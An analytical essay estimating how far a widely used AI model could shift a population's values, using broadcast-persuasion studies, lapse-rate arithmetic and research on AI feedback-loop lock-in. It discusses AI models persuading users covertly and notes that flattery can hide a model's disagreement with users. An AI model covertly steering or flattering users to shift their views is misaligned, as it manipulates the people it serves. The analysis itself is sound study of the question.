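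Broadcast effect sizes could be a lower bound for the effect of a widely used AI model. Unlike a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same message, an AI model can answer each objection, adapt its argument to the person and continue for as long as that person likes. In experiments, AI models told to persuade have been more persuasive than campaign videos and champion debaters, which suggests that such a model with a radio station's audience should have at least a radio station's effect. This may not apply to models that haven't been told to persuade. Hidden arguments on a subject that users seldom raised had almost no effect, much less than broadcasters achieved.

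Broadcasting may be a poor guide to the influence of an AI model that gives private advice. People often ask for advice before they have made up their minds, and may act on the answer immediately. The adviser also chooses which options to mention, so it can influence a decision without arguing for anything. A doctor, teacher or priest might be a better comparison than a radio station. These differences are a good reason not to apply the broadcasters' effect sizes to AI models. But as with broadcasters, any estimate of an adviser's influence has to account for how many people consult it, how many of them change their minds, and how many later change back. The broadcasting studies are most useful for showing how widely these numbers can vary.

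### Which differences change the estimate

After one round of consultation, the share of the population holding the model's view rises by

c × (1 − h) × f

Here c is the share of people who consult the model on the question, h is the share of those people who already hold the view it presents, and f is the persuasion rate. A difference between radio and AI affects this estimate only if it changes c, h, f or the rate at which people later return to their old view.

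Exposure probably varies more than persuasiveness. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A widely used AI model may still seldom discuss a particular question. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment on basic income, the average participant in the hidden-persuasion group had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, or about eight a year at that pace. A general value, such as how much weight to give to tradition or personal freedom, could affect answers on many subjects, so users might encounter it far more often than a view on one policy.

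Trust changes the persuasion rate and can even make it negative. *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's review of evidence on AI and elections, describes a study in which repeatedly hearing Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. An AI model that many people see as partisan could have a similarly divided effect.

Broadcasts can coordinate people because each listener knows that others heard the same message. People who get private answers from an AI model mostly lack that knowledge, so an estimate of the model's effect should leave coordination out. This changes the estimate a lot for protests or mob violence, but little for what people privately value.

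### One round of consultation

Suppose 40% of adults consult the same model on a contested question, and half of them do not yet hold its view.

1. The model can win over at most 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of adults.
2. With a persuasion rate of 10%, it wins over 0.2 × 0.1, which adds 2 percentage points to the share who hold its view.
3. With a rate of 36.8%, the published figure for German radio in 1930, it adds about 7 points.

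If half of all adults held the view at the start, the share would rise to 52% or 57%. Either change could decide a close referendum but would fall far short of replacing a society's values. Any backfire would reduce the gain. If the model also led 4% of the users who already held the view to drop it, the gain at the lower persuasion rate would shrink from 2 points to 1.2.

An audience of 40% for one question is a generous assumption, given that only about a quarter of American adults use any chatbot daily and few conversations concern elections. The effect also depends on how opinion is split at the start. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which AI alters what some users write, and compares a network where 60% of users adopt it with one where nobody does. People in the simulation also influence each other, so a small shift in opinion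 can spread. The long-run average opinion shifted most when people were almost evenly divided and the AI's bias favoured the slightly smaller side. An even split is therefore a useful case to test, but it may exaggerate the effect on questions where most people already agree.

### The same answers every year

Now suppose that every year, 40% of the people who did not originally hold the model's view consult it, and it persuades 10% of those who consult it and are not already persuaded. It then persuades 4% of the unpersuaded each year. Some of those it persuaded earlier lapse, meaning they return to their original view.

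With 30% lapsing each year, the persuaded share is 4% after one year. In the second year the model wins over 4% of the remaining 96%, or 3.8%, and loses 30% of the original 4%, or 1.2%, which brings the share to 6.6%. Growth stops when gains equal losses. If P is the persuaded share and L is the share of persuaded people who lapse each year, that happens when 0.04 × (1 − P) = L × P, so

P = 0.04/(0.04 + L)

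P settles near 12% with 30% lapsing and near 67% with 2% lapsing. These people make up half the population, so overall support for the model's view rises by about 6 points in the first case and 33 in the second, even though the persuasion rate is the same.

The table adds the higher persuasion rate and a much faster lapse. It shows the share of original opponents who hold the model's view.

| Lapse each year | 10% rate, after ten years | 10% rate, eventually | 36.8% rate, after ten years | 36.8% rate, eventually |
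|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 4% | 14% | 14% |
| 30% | 12% | 12% | 33% | 33% |
| 2% | 31% | 67% | 74% | 88% |

The eventual share depends only on the ratio of the persuasion rate to the lapse rate, so halving the lapse rate has the same effect as doubling the persuasion rate. The lapse rate matters more in practice because its plausible range is wider. Published persuasion rates for the broadcasters run from about 3% to 37%, a factor of about 11. The lapse rates in the table differ by a factor of 45, and there is some evidence for both extremes.

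In the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the effect of talking to an AI model had faded, which at a constant rate is about 90% a year. Forza Italia's advantage in towns that received Mediaset early did not shrink between 1994 and 2008, although something other than lasting persuasion may have sustained it. East Germans' preference for the products they had seen advertised was in between, and disappeared within eight years of reunification.

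Over shorter periods, the persuasion rate matters about as much as the lapse rate. If 30% of persuaded people lapse each year, raising the persuasion rate to 36.8% brings the share persuaded after ten years to 33%. Cutting the lapse rate to 2% instead brings it to 31%. A low lapse rate has its full effect only after decades, since at the lower persuasion rate the share takes about 11 years to get halfway to 67%.

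Decay doesn't have to be constant either. Suppose six-sevenths of the people a model persuades soon change back, and the remaining seventh lapse at only 2% a year. The model then makes lasting converts of about 0.6% of the unpersuaded each year, instead of 4%. These converts would make up 5% of the original opponents after ten years and 22% eventually, but it would take 27 years to reach half of that 22%. An effect that looks negligible in a one-year study could become large over a lifetime if the model gave the same answers throughout.

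### What repetition adds

All these figures assume that each year's conversations are as persuasive as the first year's. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to test this with partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion*. In an experiment that began with 7,393 Americans, some read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, some read another article. A single Fox article still had a measurable effect two weeks after people read it, but the MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

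Baum and colleagues learned almost nothing about the effect of reading a second article. The 95% interval for the effect of reading two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of reading one. No combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and they calculate that a proper test would need an unrealistically large number of participants. The earlier studies they review disagree about whether a second exposure adds less than the first or nothing at all.

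Companies with popular chatbots could run much better experiments, because they have millions of users and can randomise what a model tells each user for months. Trying to change people's politics this way would raise ethical problems, but experiments on less contentious subjects could also show whether effects accumulate.

### Who consults the model, and what else they hear

The yearly calculation makes several other assumptions that affect the result.

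- A different 40% of people consult the model each year. If it is always the same 40%, the persuaded share among the original opponents settles at 10% instead of 12%, or at 33% instead of 67%, because the model never reaches the others.
- Everyone is equally persuadable. If only a tenth of the original opponents are open to persuasion and the rest never change their minds, the share can never exceed 10%, however slowly people lapse.
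- The model gives the same answers for decades. The data that Qiu and colleagues analysed include three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within about a year. For the calculation to apply, a slant would have to survive many such replacements.
- People do not persuade one another. Converts could spread the model's view, or friends and family could bring them back.

It also leaves out rivals. A rival source with the opposing view wins back some of the people the model persuaded, and also persuades some who agreed with the model from the start. The next table shows how many percentage points the model's view eventually gains across the whole population if 50% held it at the start. Each year, the model persuades 4% of the people it could still persuade, and a rival half as strong persuades 2%.

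| Rival source | Gain with 30% lapsing | Gain with 2% lapsing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 33 points |
| Half as strong | 3 points | 12.5 points |
| Equally strong | 0 | 0 |

An equally strong rival cancels the average effect, even though both sources keep changing people's minds. If 2% lapse, 40% of the people on each side would eventually hold the other side's view. Competition protects against a drift in one direction, but it doesn't stop AI models from influencing people.

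This protection depends on the rival models disagreeing, so having several companies in the market helps little if their models give much the same answers. If a second model reached just as many people but leaned the same way, the persuaded share among the original opponents would settle near 21% with 30% lapsing, or 80% with 2% lapsing.

### When models learn from the people they influence

The calculation so far treats the model's values as fixed. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, lock-in comes instead from a loop in which an AI model and its users learn from each other. They all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements of it and combines them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines all the users' estimates and sends them the result. The users treat that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so everyone counts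 the same measurements repeatedly.

Whether this leads them astray depends on

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ1 is the weight that the AI gives to each user's estimate, and λ2 is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Suppose there are 100 users.

- If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25. Old evidence loses three-quarters of its weight each time it goes round the loop, and new measurements gradually lead everyone to the truth.
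- If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. Old evidence gains weight so quickly that errors in the earliest measurements overwhelm everything people learn later. The group becomes more and more confident in a false answer.

The dividing line is a product of 1. Having millions of users does not by itself guarantee lock-in because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users would work against lock-in. The loop requires a model that learns from its users. If λ1 is zero, the product is zero, so the argument does not apply to a model whose values never change.

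The researchers first tested the idea on 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted a simulated authority. The authority's opinions were a summary of the simulated people's own. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme, such as the view that population decline is good. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about how real people would behave.

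Their other test used 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They checked whether the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster when a new version arrived. This happened after all three updates they could examine, although one of those results did not hold under some other measures of variety. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

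These results are too mixed to establish a feedback loop. People may ask about a narrower range of subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, without any change in their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

A personal assistant could cause another kind of lock-in, by holding people to their own past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a theoretical study from Google DeepMind, model assistants that gradually learn each user's values while also influencing them. If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user's values trail behind them by

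(α + λ)/(λ × w)

steps of time. Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the study's standard settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for somebody without an assistant. If the assistant updates only a fifth as quickly, the lag grows to 120 steps.

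The same equations also apply to the original worry about a model with fixed values. If the assistant never updates and circumstances stay the same, the user ends up a fraction α/(α + w) of the way from the values that experience favours to the assistant's. With the standard settings, that fraction is two-thirds. The formula has the same form as the one for yearly persuasion, with learning from experience in place of lapsing. A fixed model would therefore have most influence on values that people seldom test in everyday life. The two-thirds figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Tomašev and colleagues chose their settings instead of measuring them.

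They also assume that people use an assistant less when its values differ from theirs. On their scale, use falls to 82% when the values are 0.2 apart and to 29% when they are 0.5 apart. A model with values far from its users' would soon lose most of them, while one with slightly different values would keep them and could shift their values toward its own. Flattery weakens this safeguard because it hides the disagreement. If flattery removed four-fifths of the effect of disagreement on use, people 0.5 away would still use the assistant 78% of the time.

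### The case that mass persuasion nearly always fails

Some sceptics think the persuasion rate is so close to zero that the rest of the calculation hardly matters. In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. *The evolution of trust*, published in strategy+business, quotes him as calling even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda "surprisingly ineffective at changing people's minds".

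The German evidence supports part of this, since broadcasts moved only a few percent of voters and probably put off some listeners in tolerant cities. But propaganda that sways few voters can still matter politically, as it may have for the Nazis' narrow majority in March 1933.

Simon and Altay cite more recent evidence. An analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. This directly challenges the assumption that the effects of repetition add up, and few people will ever discuss one political question with an AI model 754 times.

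But it is hard to persuade people with campaign advertising, because voters know who paid for it, opponents run advertisements of their own, and most people already have opinions about the candidates. Someone who asks an AI model a question has chosen to hear the answer and may not have an opinion yet. Simon and Altay accept that people readily change their beliefs when they trust a source. Most people believed the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death at once, for example, because they trusted journalists to report it correctly.

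In a 2024 survey that they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7% used it for that purpose. They expect trust to grow as models get more accurate and more people use them. Mercier's conditions for changing people's minds, as quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, are "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". A model that has given someone good advice for ten years could also meet all three. The reviewer thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work.

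Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, replies that people will discount claims they dislike from AI models, as they do with claims from politicians and news organisations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But such a label only identifies the source of a message. Learning that a model favours one side could reduce trust much more, as it did for some viewers of Russian television in Ukraine.

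How much a model could change people's values may depend on whether they trust it on moral questions because it has been reliable on practical ones. Users can find out whether a recipe worked or a tax form was correct, and they will lose trust in a model that is often wrong. They have no comparable way to check its view on how much people owe their parents, so a slant there could last much longer without reducing their trust.
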